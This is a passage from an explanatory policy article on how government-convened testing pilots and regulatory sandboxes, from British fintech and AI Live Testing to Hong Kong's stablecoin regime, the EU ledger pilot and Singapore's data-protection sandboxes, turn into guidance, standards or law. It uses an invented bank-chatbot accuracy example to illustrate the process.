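# Government-Convened Voluntary Testing Pilots as a Route to Binding AI Rules

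## What is a voluntary testing pilot, and how can its results become binding?

A voluntary testing pilot is a time-limited exercise in which a public body invites organisations to have a product or system tested, and the organisations choose whether to join. Governments have used pilots and related schemes for financial technology, software that handles personal data and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). Officials usually want to see how a technology behaves before they decide what to require of it. Scoring badly in a pilot does not in itself break the law, but the pilot's methods, thresholds and vocabulary sometimes appear later in documents that companies must follow.

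Hardening is the process by which a voluntary practice gains legal or supervisory consequences. It ends in a binding norm, a requirement whose breach can lead to a fine, a lost licence or a worse rating from a supervisor. Some pilots never get that far. Those that do raise a suspicion of regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. A pilot can also produce a rule without building much safety capacity, meaning the staff, methods, access, evidence and powers needed to find a hazard and get it fixed.

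### Pilots, sandboxes and toolkits

Pilots and sandboxes differ in what the public body offers, though writers on technology policy often use the terms interchangeably. A regulatory sandbox lets selected firms try out a product under a regulator's supervision, with guidance, temporary legal relief or both. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) quotes an OECD definition of sandboxes as "controlled experiments with selected participants over defined periods of time". Ahern credits the idea to Sir Mark Walport, then the British government's chief scientific adviser, who modelled it on clinical trials of medicines. The United Kingdom opened the first sandbox for financial technology in 2016, and regulators in many countries have since copied it. Ahern knew of such schemes in 19 of the European Union's 27 member states in 2024.

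A public toolkit is a set of testing software, checklists or methods that a public body publishes for anyone to use, without selecting participants or having a regulator observe the tests. One example is AI Verify, Singapore's toolkit for testing AI systems. In March 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, announced another toolkit, for managing AI risk. A consortium of leading financial institutions and other industry partners developed it, according to Rahmat Lim's *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026), a law firm's notice.

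Sandboxes differ in whether the regulator relaxes any rules. Fenwick, Vermeulen and Corrales Compagnucci (2018), in *Business and Regulatory Responses to Artificial Intelligence*, described the British scheme as a "firm-specific, deregulated space", in which a firm could try a product on real customers without meeting all the usual requirements. The scheme instead set conditions on the test. By default it ran for three to six months, with enough customers to yield statistically useful data, and the firm had to tell those customers about the test and any compensation. Ahern's account of the same scheme emphasizes the regulator's role in guiding firms through financial rules written without their products in mind. She reports that commentators disagree about how far a sandbox should relax rules, and that some regulators refuse to relax them, some tailor the relief to the firm, and some leave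 their position unclear.

The European Union's 2024 AI Act lets a company develop, train and test an AI system for a limited time before selling it, supervised by a national authority. The authority can help the company understand what the law requires but, on Ahern's reading, cannot relax the law for the company during the test.

Some pilots leave the law as it is, offer no interpretation of it, and only measure how a product performs. This is a form of assurance, meaning testing or auditing in which someone other than the builder provides grounds for trusting a system. The participant may be a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own products or work, such as a hospital or a bank. If the pilot concerns a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, the participant is more likely to be the company that built it.

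Officials can learn different things from each arrangement. If a regulator suspends a rule for six months and nothing goes wrong, it has some evidence that the rule was stricter than necessary, though the evidence is weak when only a handful of firms take part. If it only explains the rule, it learns where the text confuses people. A pilot that only tests a product produces methods and numbers but doesn't settle how lawmakers should use them.

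### How a test result travels

In an invented example, a country's financial supervisor convenes a pilot on chatbots that answer bank customers' questions about fees, loans and lost cards. Six banks volunteer. An outside testing firm asks each chatbot 400 questions taken from real customer logs, and two graders mark each answer true or false. The six chatbots give 8, 12, 14, 18, 26 and 40 false answers, or 2%, 3%, 3.5%, 4.5%, 6.5% and 10%.

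The banks and the testing firm then report what they found. These reports leave out some findings, because a bank may not want rivals or the supervisor's enforcement staff to read about its worst failures. Ahern lists confidentiality among the reasons companies may stay away from AI sandboxes altogether.

Next, officials generalise from the results. Four of the six chatbots gave false answers to under 5% of questions, so the supervisor proposes a limit of no more than 5% for every bank's chatbot. This applies results from six volunteers to the whole country, although banks that volunteer for a test may well be better than average at passing it. The limit is based on what most of the volunteers achieved, and the results don't show that it is safe for customers.

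*Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) describes this stage more generally, using the sociologist James Coleman's model of how society-wide pressures connect with individual behaviour. The lawmaker at the top puts pressure on firms at the bottom, which produce evidence as they adjust their practice. One firm's experience is too weak a signal to change the law, so organisations in the middle have to collect evidence from many firms, interpret it and pass it up. Under the AI Act, this middle layer includes the European Commission's AI Office, a board of member-state representatives, an advisory forum of stakeholders, and the European standards bodies CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. The paper describes this layer as a filter. Whoever summarises the six banks' results therefore decides much of what the lawmaker learns about them.

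A draft then goes to consultation, where banks that stayed out of the pilot, consumer groups and companies that sell chatbots may see the 5% figure for the first time. How much consultation the law requires depends on the document. In the United States, regulations generally have to go through notice and comment, as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau notes. Regulators may also consult on texts that will not be law. MAS, for example, consulted on its guidelines on AI risk from 13 November 2025 to 31 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation. MAS issued the final text on 7 October 2026. The parts on oversight and risk management take effect a year later, and the parts on controls over a system's life cycle take effect in October 2028, almost three years after the draft appeared.

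Finally, an institution adopts the text, and the kind of institution determines what form the text can take. A regulator can issue guidance, or rules within its existing powers. A standards body can agree a specification, and only a legislature can pass a statute. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues distinguish three levels of the same legal requirement: broad obligations in legislation, more detailed regulatory texts and standards, and the software requirements and tests that engineers work with. The banks' 5% started at the level of tests. It may move to a higher level, or lawmakers may leave it there and write a general duty into legislation.

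### Degrees of bindingness

The 5% limit can take several legal forms, which differ in who enforces it and what happens to a bank that fails to meet it.

| Degree | Who enforces it | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|
| Published guidance | Nobody | Nothing in law; perhaps some embarrassment |
| Supervisory expectation | The supervisor, through inspections and ratings | A worse risk assessment and closer attention, in some countries |
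| Technical standard | Certifiers and business partners | A lost certificate, or damages if a contract names the standard |
| Standard with presumption of conformity | The regulator responsible for the underlying law | The presumption; the firm must prove compliance another way |
| Safe harbour | The court or agency deciding on liability | The protection from liability |
| Licence or procurement condition | The licensing authority or the public buyer | The licence or the contract |
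| Statute | Regulators, prosecutors and courts | Fines, orders, damages, sometimes criminal penalties |

Suppose a seventh bank stayed out of the invented pilot, and its chatbot gives false answers to 8% of questions. If the supervisor only publishes a report recommending a maximum of 5%, the bank doesn't have to change its chatbot to meet that figure. Ordinary law still applies, so a customer whom the chatbot misled about a loan fee can complain under consumer law.

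The supervisor might instead move the same sentence into its guidelines. The sentence then becomes a supervisory expectation, which is not law but which the regulator uses when judging the firms it supervises, and an examiner will ask the seventh bank about its 8%. MAS's AI guidelines are expectations of this kind. According to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), they cover all financial institutions and all AI technologies. They ask for clear accountability, risk controls across a system's life cycle and management of AI from outside suppliers, while letting firms fit their approach to their own risks. Breaking an MAS guideline is not a crime and brings no civil penalty, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's guide *Consequences of regulatory breach*, which discusses earlier guidelines on outsourcing and technology risk. But how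 well an institution observes the guidelines may affect MAS's overall assessment of that institution's risk.

The label's effect varies by country. In 2021 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, adopted a rule under which it does not take enforcement action or issue supervisory criticism against a bank for failing to follow guidance. Ignoring guidance could therefore hurt the seventh bank in Singapore but, on paper, not in the United States. In practice the difference is probably smaller, since an American examiner who thinks a chatbot is unsafe can object to the chatbot itself.

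A technical standard is a specification agreed in a standards body, and it is voluntary unless a law, contract or regulator relies on it. Standards committees have to settle details that a guideline can leave vague. In the chatbot case, the committee must first decide how to apply the 5% limit. The bank with 12 false answers out of 400 has an observed rate of 3%, but 400 questions are only a sample, and the range of true rates that fits this result at the 95% confidence level is about 1.7% to 5.2% (by Wilson's method, a common formula for such ranges). The bank passes if the standard compares the observed rate with the limit, but fails if the whole range must lie below 5%. Under the stricter rule, the same 3% measured on 800 questions would pass, because the range would narrow to between 2.0% and 4.4%. The committee must also decide how to count refusals to answer. If refusals do not count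 as false, a bank can get under the limit by having its chatbot decline hard questions.

None of this obliges the seventh bank to do anything, but it cannot get a certificate. Its supplier may be worse off if their contract promised a chatbot that met the standard.

The standard gains legal effect when a law relies on it. For example, a statute might require bank chatbots to be "adequately accurate" and create a presumption of conformity, a legal rule that whoever follows a named standard is taken to meet the matching legal requirement. A bank that passes the standard's test would then not need to argue about what "adequately" means unless the regulator produced evidence against it. The seventh bank would not have broken the law by scoring 8%, but it would have to show adequate accuracy another way, which would probably cost more and might not work.

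The AI Act uses this technique for harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk get the presumption if they follow those standards. Ahern points out that time in a sandbox does not give a company the presumption, even though it may have spent months working through the requirements with the authority. She treats this as one reason companies might prefer to follow the standards and skip the sandbox. For a pilot's organisers, it suggests that getting a method into a standard may matter more than how many companies took part.

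A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects those who follow a named framework or practice from liability for harm. Suppose a chatbot tells a customer that she can repay her mortgage early without charge. She does so, the bank bills her, and she sues. If the legislature has made the 5% testing procedure a safe harbour, a bank that followed it can show the court its test records and escape some or all of the claim. The seventh bank does not have this protection, though the customer must still prove her case. An important choice in designing the rule is whether the bank must meet the limit or only run the test.

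A public authority can also make the limit a condition of something a company wants. The supervisor could write 5% into the seventh bank's licence, and a city government could write it into the contract for its housing office's chatbot. A company that missed the limit could then lose its licence or contract. Such a condition applies only to the company that accepts it, but it binds that company as firmly as a statute would, and an agency can often impose it without new legislation.

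A statute applies the 5% limit to every bank, and a result of 8% is a breach in itself. Many legislatures let regulators make detailed rules under a statute, and these regulations are also binding. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau distinguishes them from guidance because agencies can take enforcement action against firms that violate them. But a number in a statute is slow to change. If chatbots improve until 1% is easy to achieve, a bank can legally stay at 4.9% until the legislature amends the law.

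The order of the table is only a rough guide to strength. An expectation that an examiner raises every year may change behaviour more than a standard that no contract mentions. A practice also does not have to pass through the degrees one by one. The same 5% may appear in a guideline, a standard and several contracts at once.

### Why governments start soft

The supervisor in the invented example could have asked for a statute at the start, but governments often prefer something weaker. A large literature examines why they choose soft law, meaning rules of conduct that are not legally binding but may still have practical effects. In an influential 2000 account of agreements between states, the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal compared arrangements on three dimensions. Obligation is how firmly an arrangement binds, precision is how exactly it defines the conduct it calls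 for, and delegation is how far a third party such as a court may interpret and apply it. Hard law is strong on all three, and soft law is weaker on at least one. Abbott and Snidal argued that states and other actors often have good reason to prefer soft law because it is easier to agree on, copes better with uncertainty, requires states to give up less sovereignty and helps parties with different interests compromise.

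Most of the argument about states also applies to companies and regulators, though the part about sovereignty applies only if the pilot crosses borders. On this theory, governments will turn to pilots when they do not yet know what rule they want, or when the people who would have to agree on one disagree. The practice is more likely to become binding as the uncertainty falls and as someone comes to gain from holding others to it. If the non-binding version works, or if the disagreement lasts, the theory allows for the practice to stay non-binding indefinitely without having failed.

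The three dimensions also help explain how a pilot can matter a great deal without creating a new duty. In the chatbot example, the statute binds every bank but is vague, requiring only adequate accuracy. The pilot's nonbinding report can make that existing duty more precise by recommending 5%.

Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin start from learning, whereas Abbott and Snidal start from interests. Sabel and Zeitlin (2011) define experimentalist governance as a process in which central and local bodies set provisional goals and measures with outside stakeholders. Local bodies choose how to pursue the goals. In return, they report regularly and submit to a peer review that compares their results with those of others who tried different means. The goals, measures and procedures then come up for revision. In *Learning from Difference*, Sabel and Zeitlin (2007) had already found this pattern across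 much of European Union policy and named two conditions that make it possible: policymakers recognize that they do not know how to reach their goals, and no single actor is strong enough to impose a solution.

One of their cases resembles the route from pilot to rule. The Water Framework Directive of 2000 required member states to bring their waters to "good" status by 2015, but left much of "good" to be defined later. In 2001 the national officials in charge of water policy set up a forum that the directive had not provided for. Its working groups wrote non-binding guidance on indicators and values, building on what member states already did. The European Commission and the member states could then make such guidance binding through a committee procedure, as they did for the rules on national reporting.

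Sabel and Zeitlin concede that peer review can fail on its own, because participants may take part only superficially or arrange their information to look good. Their remedy is what contract law calls a penalty default, a fallback rule so unwelcome that the parties would rather share what they know and work out something better. For example, the European Commission periodically threatened to use its competition powers when talks stalled in the forum where European electricity regulators, ministries and companies met from 1998. Sabel and Zeitlin argue that the fallback works because everyone can see how badly it would suit their situation.

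The theory implies that six banks will report their chatbots' failures more candidly if the alternative is a ban on chatbots answering any question about loans than if the alternative is no action. A single pilot may have shared measures and reports from participants, but an experimentalist would expect little from it if nobody compares the different approaches or comes back to revise the 5%. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues take a compatible view of AI law. They think some legal uncertainty is useful because it gives developers, auditors and regulators room to work out what an abstract requirement means in practice, and they warn that fixing the instruments too early would cut that learning short.

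Neither theory has much evidence that the approach works. Sabel and Zeitlin wrote in 2007 that they were describing institutions as their designers intended them, and that the evidence did not allow a broad judgement of their effectiveness. Almost two decades later, Ahern still found a shortage of empirical research on what regulatory sandboxes achieve. The best-supported finding she cites is that venture investment in financial technology tends to rise where a regulator opens a sandbox. This is evidence that sandboxes appeal to investors, but we can learn almost nothing from it about the quality of the rules that follow.

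### Telling influence from sequence

A pilot must come before a rule to influence it, but coming first is not evidence that it did. Officials may have decided on the rule before the pilot began, or a scandal or a law in another country may have prompted both.

Two further facts do count as evidence: that officials named the pilot as a source, in a consultation paper, an explanatory note or the rule itself, and that the pilot's wording or method reappears in the rule. In the chatbot case, a 5% limit in a statute would be weak evidence that the pilot's method had been reused, because 5% is a round number that anyone might pick. A statute that required 400 questions from customer logs and two graders would be strong evidence, because drafters would be unlikely to choose that combination independently.

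Both kinds of evidence can mislead. Officials often thank participants out of politeness, so a mention in a foreword shows less than a paragraph explaining which result changed the draft. Shared wording may come from a source that the pilot and the rule both copied, such as an international standard. Publication dates can also mislead, because drafting and testing often overlap. MAS announced its toolkit in March 2026, after the consultation on its AI guidelines had closed and before the final text came out, so the dates alone don't show whether the toolkit shaped the guidelines or the draft guidelines shaped the toolkit.

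The test will also miss some influence. For example, an official who attended the six banks' meetings may later draft rules differently without recording why.

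## Which financial rules grew out of sandboxes?

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers, runs the sandbox that many other countries copied. Regulators elsewhere have since said that their own sandboxes led to new rules on matters such as identity checks and crowdfunding. Hong Kong ran a sandbox while writing a law on digital money, and the European Union passed a temporary law to learn what a permanent one should contain. The evidence that testing shaped the rules is much stronger in some of these cases than in others.

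### The British sandbox

A firm must meet five criteria to enter the FCA's sandbox. Its product must fall within the FCA's remit, be genuinely new and benefit consumers, and the firm must be ready to test and need the regulator's support. Under the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria*, a firm has a weaker claim to support if it already has a dedicated supervisor or a large compliance staff, or if its business fits the existing rules easily. The scheme therefore favours products that fit the existing rules poorly, which can help officials see where the rules need work.

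Firms originally applied in cohorts during fixed windows, but since 2021 they have been able to apply at any time. The FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox* describes a screening of two or three weeks, then a fuller review of 8 to 12 weeks that ends with a decision by a panel of senior staff. A firm that fails the screening cannot appeal.

A successful applicant still needs the FCA's permission for any regulated activity, and usually gets restricted authorisation, a licence that covers only the agreed test. According to the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox*, the regulator can also explain how it would apply a rule to the test, or waive one of its own rules that is too burdensome, but it cannot waive national or international law. If neither tool fits, it can write a letter promising no disciplinary action during the test. Customers keep any claims they have against the firm. This relief is much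 narrower than the "deregulated space" that Fenwick and colleagues described in 2018, and the FCA now warns applicants that the sandbox does not exempt them from regulation.

Tests normally last about six months and involve a limited number of customers, under safeguards set out in a testing plan. The firm then has three months to submit a final report. If the test went well, the firm can apply to remove the restrictions from its licence.

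The FCA dropped its sandbox's cohorts partly because of what it had learned from running the sandbox. King's *FCA opens up regulatory sandbox* quotes the regulator's reasons: "the lessons learned since its inception in 2016" and a recommendation from the Kalifa Review of the British fintech industry. The FCA gave these reasons publicly, so the influence is clear, but the change only makes it easier to apply to the sandbox and puts no new duty on anyone.

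The sandbox's effects on the FCA's rulebook are harder to trace. A waiver or a piece of individual guidance applies to one firm and one test. The FCA also keeps firms' proposals confidential, so outsiders can rarely compare what a firm tested with what a later rule requires.

The World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020) counted 73 fintech sandboxes in 57 countries. The ScaleUp Institute's *FCA Regulatory Sandbox*, a profile by a British organisation that supports growing companies, gives a newer figure of 199 sandboxes in 92 countries, though it may include schemes outside finance. The profile also reports that the FCA has accepted more than 200 firms from over 630 applications. Of the firms that finished testing, 60% have since made progress such as finding funding or partners, launching a product or winning industry recognition. Firms can make this progress without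 any rule changing, so these figures don't measure the sandbox's effect on rules.

### What regulators say they changed

The best-known attempt to count rule changes is the *Regulatory Sandbox Global Survey* (2019) by the World Bank and CGAP, a partnership that promotes financial services for poor people. The survey team approached 62 financial regulators between February and April 2019 and received 31 responses, covering 28 countries. Regulators reported accepting 200 of 522 applications to sandboxes and 1,390 of 1,889 applications to innovation hubs, where firms can get advice from a regulator without running a test.

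In the same survey, 11 of the 24 regulators that answered said these schemes had led to regulatory changes, and the other 13 said they had not. The 11 make up 46% of those that answered but only 18% of those the team had approached, and regulators with a success to report may have been more likely to respond. The question covered hubs and other schemes as well as sandboxes, so some of the 11 may have been reporting changes unrelated to sandboxes.

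The World Bank later used the same survey to report on live tests specifically. About 50% of regulators said testing had changed regulations, 36% said it had led to a full licence for a firm, and 7% said it had changed a firm's business model. Those percentages would fit answers from just 14 regulators, seven of whom would have reported a change in regulation. Neither the 50% figure nor the earlier one separates small amendments from new regimes. CGAP's *Running a Sandbox May Cost Over $1M, Survey Shows* found little quantitative evidence that sandboxes drove substantial regulatory change.

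Malaysia's central bank wanted to know whether financial firms could check new customers' identities online instead of in person. MoneyMatch, a money-transfer company, tested video calls and facial recognition in the sandbox and left in June 2019 with approval to use them. Two fintech companies and seven banks tested similar technology in a special track. That December the central bank published draft requirements for online identity checks. The World Bank says the test results helped the central bank write them. CGAP took the case as a sign that tests can inform a rule change without necessarily starting it.

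Kenya's capital markets regulator can license a firm when it leaves the sandbox, or let it operate temporarily until suitable rules exist. A company called Pezesha tested a website through which investors lend to small businesses, and the World Bank reports that the regulator used the test to write guidelines on this kind of crowdfunding. In April 2020 the country's securities depository began a five-month test of a platform for lending securities, and the regulator planned to update its regulations if the test succeeded. Such a prior commitment, if kept, is better evidence that a test influenced the rules than a polite acknowledgement afterwards.

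Dubai's financial regulator worked even more closely with one participant, an automated investment adviser called Sarwa. It studied Sarwa's operating model during the company's test, then developed the regulation that let such products into the market. The World Bank's account leaves little doubt that the test influenced the regulation. The drawback is that the regulator learned mainly from one company.

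Thailand's sandbox helped produce a common standard for QR code payments. Eight financial institutions entered in 2017, and five left with approval to offer the service to the public. By the end of 2019, more than 3.7 million merchants accepted these payments, compared with 140,000 that accepted cards. The World Bank cautions that this success depended on PromptPay, a payment system the central bank already had in place.

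Most of these accounts come from the regulators themselves or from organisations that work with them, and they rarely compare a rule's text with what the participants did. Some policymakers interviewed by the World Bank attributed regulatory change to open discussion between regulators and innovators. If they are right, regular meetings might have produced similar rules for less money. The regulators in the 2019 survey had between 1 and 25 full-time staff on their schemes and budgets from $25,000 to more than $1 million, although only some included salaries in those budgets.

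A sandbox can also leave a gap in the rules. The World Bank warns that some regulators lack the staff to adapt their rules or licences by the time firms finish testing. Those firms may then operate under fewer rules than their established competitors, and the regulator may get the blame if customers lose money.

### Hong Kong's stablecoin law

Hong Kong went from a sandbox for stablecoins to a statute and licences in just over two years. Stablecoins are digital tokens whose issuers promise to keep their value level with something else, usually an ordinary currency. In March 2024, before the law existed, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), the city's banking regulator and central banking institution, invited companies that wanted to issue stablecoins to test their plans. The HKMA's *Stablecoin Issuer Sandbox* (2024) lists getting participants' feedback on the proposed requirements as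 one of the sandbox's aims, "so that the design of the regime will be fit-for-purpose". Participants could not handle the public's money at first, and the HKMA limited the number of users and coins.

Given the dates, the tests are unlikely to have shaped the main requirements. The government and the HKMA had consulted on the law from December 2023 to February 2024, before the sandbox opened. They published their conclusions on 17 July and named the first three participants the next day. The conclusions, titled *Legislative Proposal to Implement the Regulatory Regime for Stablecoin Issuers* (2024) and issued by the HKMA and the government's financial services bureau (FSTB), kept central requirements such as full backing of all coins by reserve assets. Officials did make concessions, such as lowering the minimum share capital linked to the value of an issuer's coins, from 2% to 1%. The Hong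 Kong Legislative Council's *Background brief* (2025) attributes this reduction to "public views", and the consultation had drawn 108 submissions.

The tests could still have influenced the bill, since at least one definition changed between the July plan and the bill's publication in December 2024. Officials had planned to cover only coins on ledgers that no single party could control or alter alone, but the bill's definition of a ledger dropped that condition. A test might bring this sort of technical detail to light. However, the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Stablecoins Bill* (2024), the government's explanation to legislators, says that the definition of a stablecoin drew on an existing law against money laundering. It mentions the sandbox as a way to understand business models and convey expectations. It cites the risks of stablecoins and the recommendations of the Financial Stability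 Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, as reasons for legislating.

The legislature made further changes. Officials at first declined to let companies that run prepaid payment accounts sell stablecoins. According to the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Report of the Bills Committee on Stablecoins Bill* (2025), they agreed to allow it after considering legislators' views and how people were using stablecoins. They may have learned about that use partly from the sandbox. The same report traces many of the regulator's powers to the city's existing payments and banking laws.

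The sandbox is more likely to have influenced guidance. The HKMA had said at the start that it would use the tests to develop good practices for issuers' operations. It published its final supervision guideline on 29 July 2025, three days before the law took effect, according to its *Implementation of regulatory regime for stablecoin issuers* (2025). Sixteen months of contact with prospective issuers probably informed that text, but readers can't be sure without knowing which practice came from which test.

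The first licences followed on 10 April 2026. The HKMA had received 36 applications by its deadline the previous September, and it approved two.

| Company or group | Named as a sandbox participant, July 2024 | Licensed, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Chartered's Hong Kong bank, Animoca Brands and HKT | Yes | Yes, as Anchorpoint Financial |
| Jingdong Coinlink, part of the retailer JD.com | Yes | No |
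| RD InnoTech | Yes | No |
| HSBC | No | Yes |

One of the three sandbox groups therefore won a licence, as did one bank from outside the sandbox. The participants' apparently large advantage could be a coincidence. Assuming all three groups applied, a random draw of two licences from the 36 applications would have had a 1 − (33/36 × 32/35), or about 16%, chance of giving at least one to a sandbox group.

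Even a larger overlap would not show that the sandbox helped anyone. The HKMA wanted sound risk management and concrete uses for the coins from both sandbox and licence applicants, so a company that qualified for the sandbox was already more likely to qualify for a licence. The HKMA's *Stablecoin Issuer Sandbox* (2024) stressed that companies could apply for a licence without taking part. Both winners also had the backing of a big bank. Bloomberg's *HSBC, StanChart Get First Hong Kong Stablecoin Issuer Licenses* (2026) notes that these banks, HSBC and Standard Chartered, already issue Hong Kong's banknotes. In the HKMA's *Robust development of the regulated stablecoin ecosystem in Hong Kong* (2026), its chief executive, Eddie Yue, explained the choice by citing the winners' risk management and credible plans. He also pointed to their experience in HKMA pilots on central bank digital currency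 and tokenised deposits, but did not mention the stablecoin sandbox.

JD.com's absence probably has a political explanation, so we can't infer from it how well the company did in the tests. The company was still pursuing a licence in August 2025, according to *JD.Com Presses Ahead With Hong Kong Stablecoin License Bid* (Liao, 2025). By October it had paused its plans on the instructions of regulators in mainland China, according to *Chinese Tech Giants Halt Stablecoin Plans after Regulatory Push* (Shome, 2025), which cited the *Financial Times*.

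The law firm Davis Polk suggested that the list of sandbox participants might give other applicants some guidance on what the HKMA wanted from a licensee. A pilot can influence companies in this way even if it doesn't change the law.

Hong Kong had only two licensed stablecoin issuers in November 2026, and the HKMA has said the number will stay very small. Anchorpoint began a limited launch for institutions in August, and HSBC opened its coin to the public on 23 October. HSBC had signed up 50,000 users by 2 November, according to China Money Network's *HSBC RedCoin Draws 50,000 Users in Hong Kong Stablecoin Push* (2026).

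A separate Hong Kong sandbox led to a service instead of a rule. It opened in August 2024 to let banks test payments with tokenised deposits, which are bank deposits recorded as digital tokens. Real transactions began in November 2025, and China Money Network's *Hong Kong Expands Tokenized Debt Trials with Regulated Stablecoins* (2026) reports that banks can now settle them at any hour.

### The EU's temporary law for ledger securities

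The European Union wrote the link between pilot and rule into legislation. Its pilot regime for distributed ledgers, Regulation 2022/858, has applied since March 2023. The regime lets approved companies trade and settle shares, bonds and fund units recorded on a distributed ledger, which is a record shared across many computers. EU law normally separates the trading of securities from their settlement, the step in which the buyer pays and receives the security. Under the pilot, a single company can do both. It can also ask for exemptions from particular rules if it meets other conditions instead.

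The law keeps the experiment small by limiting what companies can admit to their systems. When a company admits a share, the issuer must be worth less than €500 million. For most bonds, the limit is €1 billion per issue. A company also cannot admit anything new that would take the total on its system above €6 billion. The law required the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national market regulators, to evaluate the regime in a report by March 2026. The European Commission then had to advise whether to extend the regime, amend it, make it permanent or end it.

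Few companies took up the offer. When ESMA published its review in June 2025, national authorities had approved only three operators, and there was little trading. ESMA nevertheless recommended a permanent regime with more flexible limits. In December 2025 the Commission proposed opening the regime to more kinds of financial instrument and raising the €6 billion limit to €100 billion. The European Parliament and the member states had to agree before the proposals could become law.

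The pilot's influence is easier to establish here than in Hong Kong, because the law required the review and the proposals amend the pilot's own text. Low uptake suggested that tight limits and an uncertain future had put companies off, which is a good reason to change both. But three lightly used systems are too little evidence to tell whether the exemptions are safe, especially for a system holding €100 billion of securities.

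### AI Live Testing

The FCA has since extended its approach to AI. In April 2025 it proposed AI Live Testing, a scheme for firms that are ready to use an AI system with real customers. It announced the first cohort that December, which included NatWest, Monzo and Santander, and planned for a second to start testing in April 2026. The FCA works with Advai, a British company that tests AI systems, to help participants decide how to evaluate theirs. The work covers the model and the people and controls around it.

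The original sandbox helps many newcomers get a licence. Banks such as NatWest already have a licence, but they need to know how to show that an AI system meets rules written without AI in mind. When the FCA launched the scheme, it said it did not plan separate rules for AI. Singapore's regulator wrote AI guidelines, but the FCA relies on existing rules such as the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

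A finding from AI Live Testing could therefore change what supervisors expect of banks without any new regulation. If a participant's method for catching bad advice works well, for example, supervisors might start asking other banks for something similar. To show that the pilot was responsible, the FCA would have to publish which tests led to which expectations. A general list of good practices would be weak evidence, since the FCA could have written much of it before the tests began.

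The lessons may also be limited to one firm, as in an American case that the World Bank describes. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau examined a lending model from Upstart, which uses machine learning and unusual data, such as borrowers' education, to judge credit risk. The model approved 27% more borrowers than traditional models, at interest rates 16% lower. The bureau gave Upstart a no-action letter for the model, which reduced the company's legal risk under fair-lending law but did not set a standard for other lenders.

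## How did data-protection pilots feed into law and standards?

Data-protection authorities have less room to experiment than financial regulators. Financial regulators often write the rules that their sandboxes relax, while data-protection authorities mostly enforce a statute that covers nearly every organisation that holds personal data. Singapore dealt with this by offering exemptions from its privacy law to companies willing to test planned amendments. It also piloted a privacy certificate that later became a national standard, and it runs a sandbox for technologies that protect personal data. The British and Norwegian authorities cannot exempt participants from the law, but they publish reports on what participants learned.

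### Singapore's offer to try the law early

Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act of 2012 relied mainly on consent. A company generally had to tell people why it wanted their data and get their agreement, unless the act listed an exception. By 2017 the government doubted that this protected people well, because most agreed without reading. Yaacob Ibrahim, the minister for communications, gave an extreme example in *From compliance to accountability* (2017). As an April Fools' joke, a British retailer had added a clause claiming customers' souls to its terms of sale, and nearly nine in ten did not opt out.

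In *Developing a Trusted Data Ecosystem to Support Singapore's Digital Economy* (2017), the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), which enforces the act, proposed two new grounds for using data without consent. Under "notification of purpose", a company could tell people how it planned to use their data instead of asking permission, if asking was impractical and the use would not harm them. "Legal or business purpose" covered cases such as fraud detection, where asking permission would tip off the fraudster. For this ground, the benefits to the public had to clearly outweigh any harm to the individual. Under both grounds, the company had to assess the risks first.

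Yaacob announced the proposals on 27 July 2017. In the same speech, he offered sandboxes so that officials could "fine-tune the details before we amend" the act. The commission's deputy head, Yeong Zee Kin, repeated the plan that September in *Singapore's Personal Data Protection Philosophies* (2017), saying that building sandboxes with companies and consumers would show officials how the changes might work in practice.

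On paper, this was a more generous offer than the FCA's waivers, because the PDPC could, with the minister's approval, exempt an organisation from any part of the act. The PDPC's *Guide to Data Sharing* (2018) set the conditions. An applicant had to name every organisation that would share the data, say how long the sharing would last, and give a specific purpose ("social research" would probably have been too broad). The sharing also had to be unlikely to harm the people concerned, or its public benefits had to outweigh the harm. The PDPC was unlikely to grant an exemption if the organisations could lawfully share the data without one.

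The PDPC illustrated the scheme with hypothetical cases. In one, three bicycle-sharing companies want to share a list of customers who damage bicycles or park them badly. Those customers are unlikely to consent to being listed, so the companies apply for a legitimate-interests exemption. They must assess the risks, publish their justification and warn customers that a bad record may stop them renting. In another case, a hospital, two charities and a public agency pool records of elderly stroke patients to match them with help. The organisations expect no harm to the patients, so they can notify the patients and give them a reasonable time to opt out.

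### Who took part

The earliest named participants were the accounting firm PwC and DEX, a Singaporean start-up, which joined a forerunner of the sandbox. In April 2018 they began a six-month pilot of a data-sharing platform with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency that regulates and promotes the digital industry, according to Smart Nation Singapore's *Data Innovation Programme Office*. IMDA then set up a wider programme based on the pilot, in consultation with the PDPC, that included a data-sharing framework and a Data Regulatory Sandbox.

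The best-documented project in that sandbox is a datathon, a competition for data scientists, held in November 2019. IMDA's *Public-Private Data Collaboration Case Study* does not name the six public and private organisations that contributed data. *Temasek Holdings enables a secure sustainable datathon with Data Republic*, a customer story about the software company Data Republic, probably describes the same event, since it covers a sandbox datathon on the same themes of health and financial well-being. Temasek is Singapore's state-owned investment company.

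The contributors wanted to combine records about the same people without revealing their identities. One government team created a "salt", a secret string that each contributor mixed with its customers' identifiers before scrambling them with a one-way formula. A customer in two datasets had the same code in both, so a second government team could match the records without seeing names. Anyone with both the salt and the matched records could have scrambled a list of known customers and looked for their codes, so the second team never received the salt. That team also produced synthetic data, artificial records with similar statistical properties, for the competitors to use.

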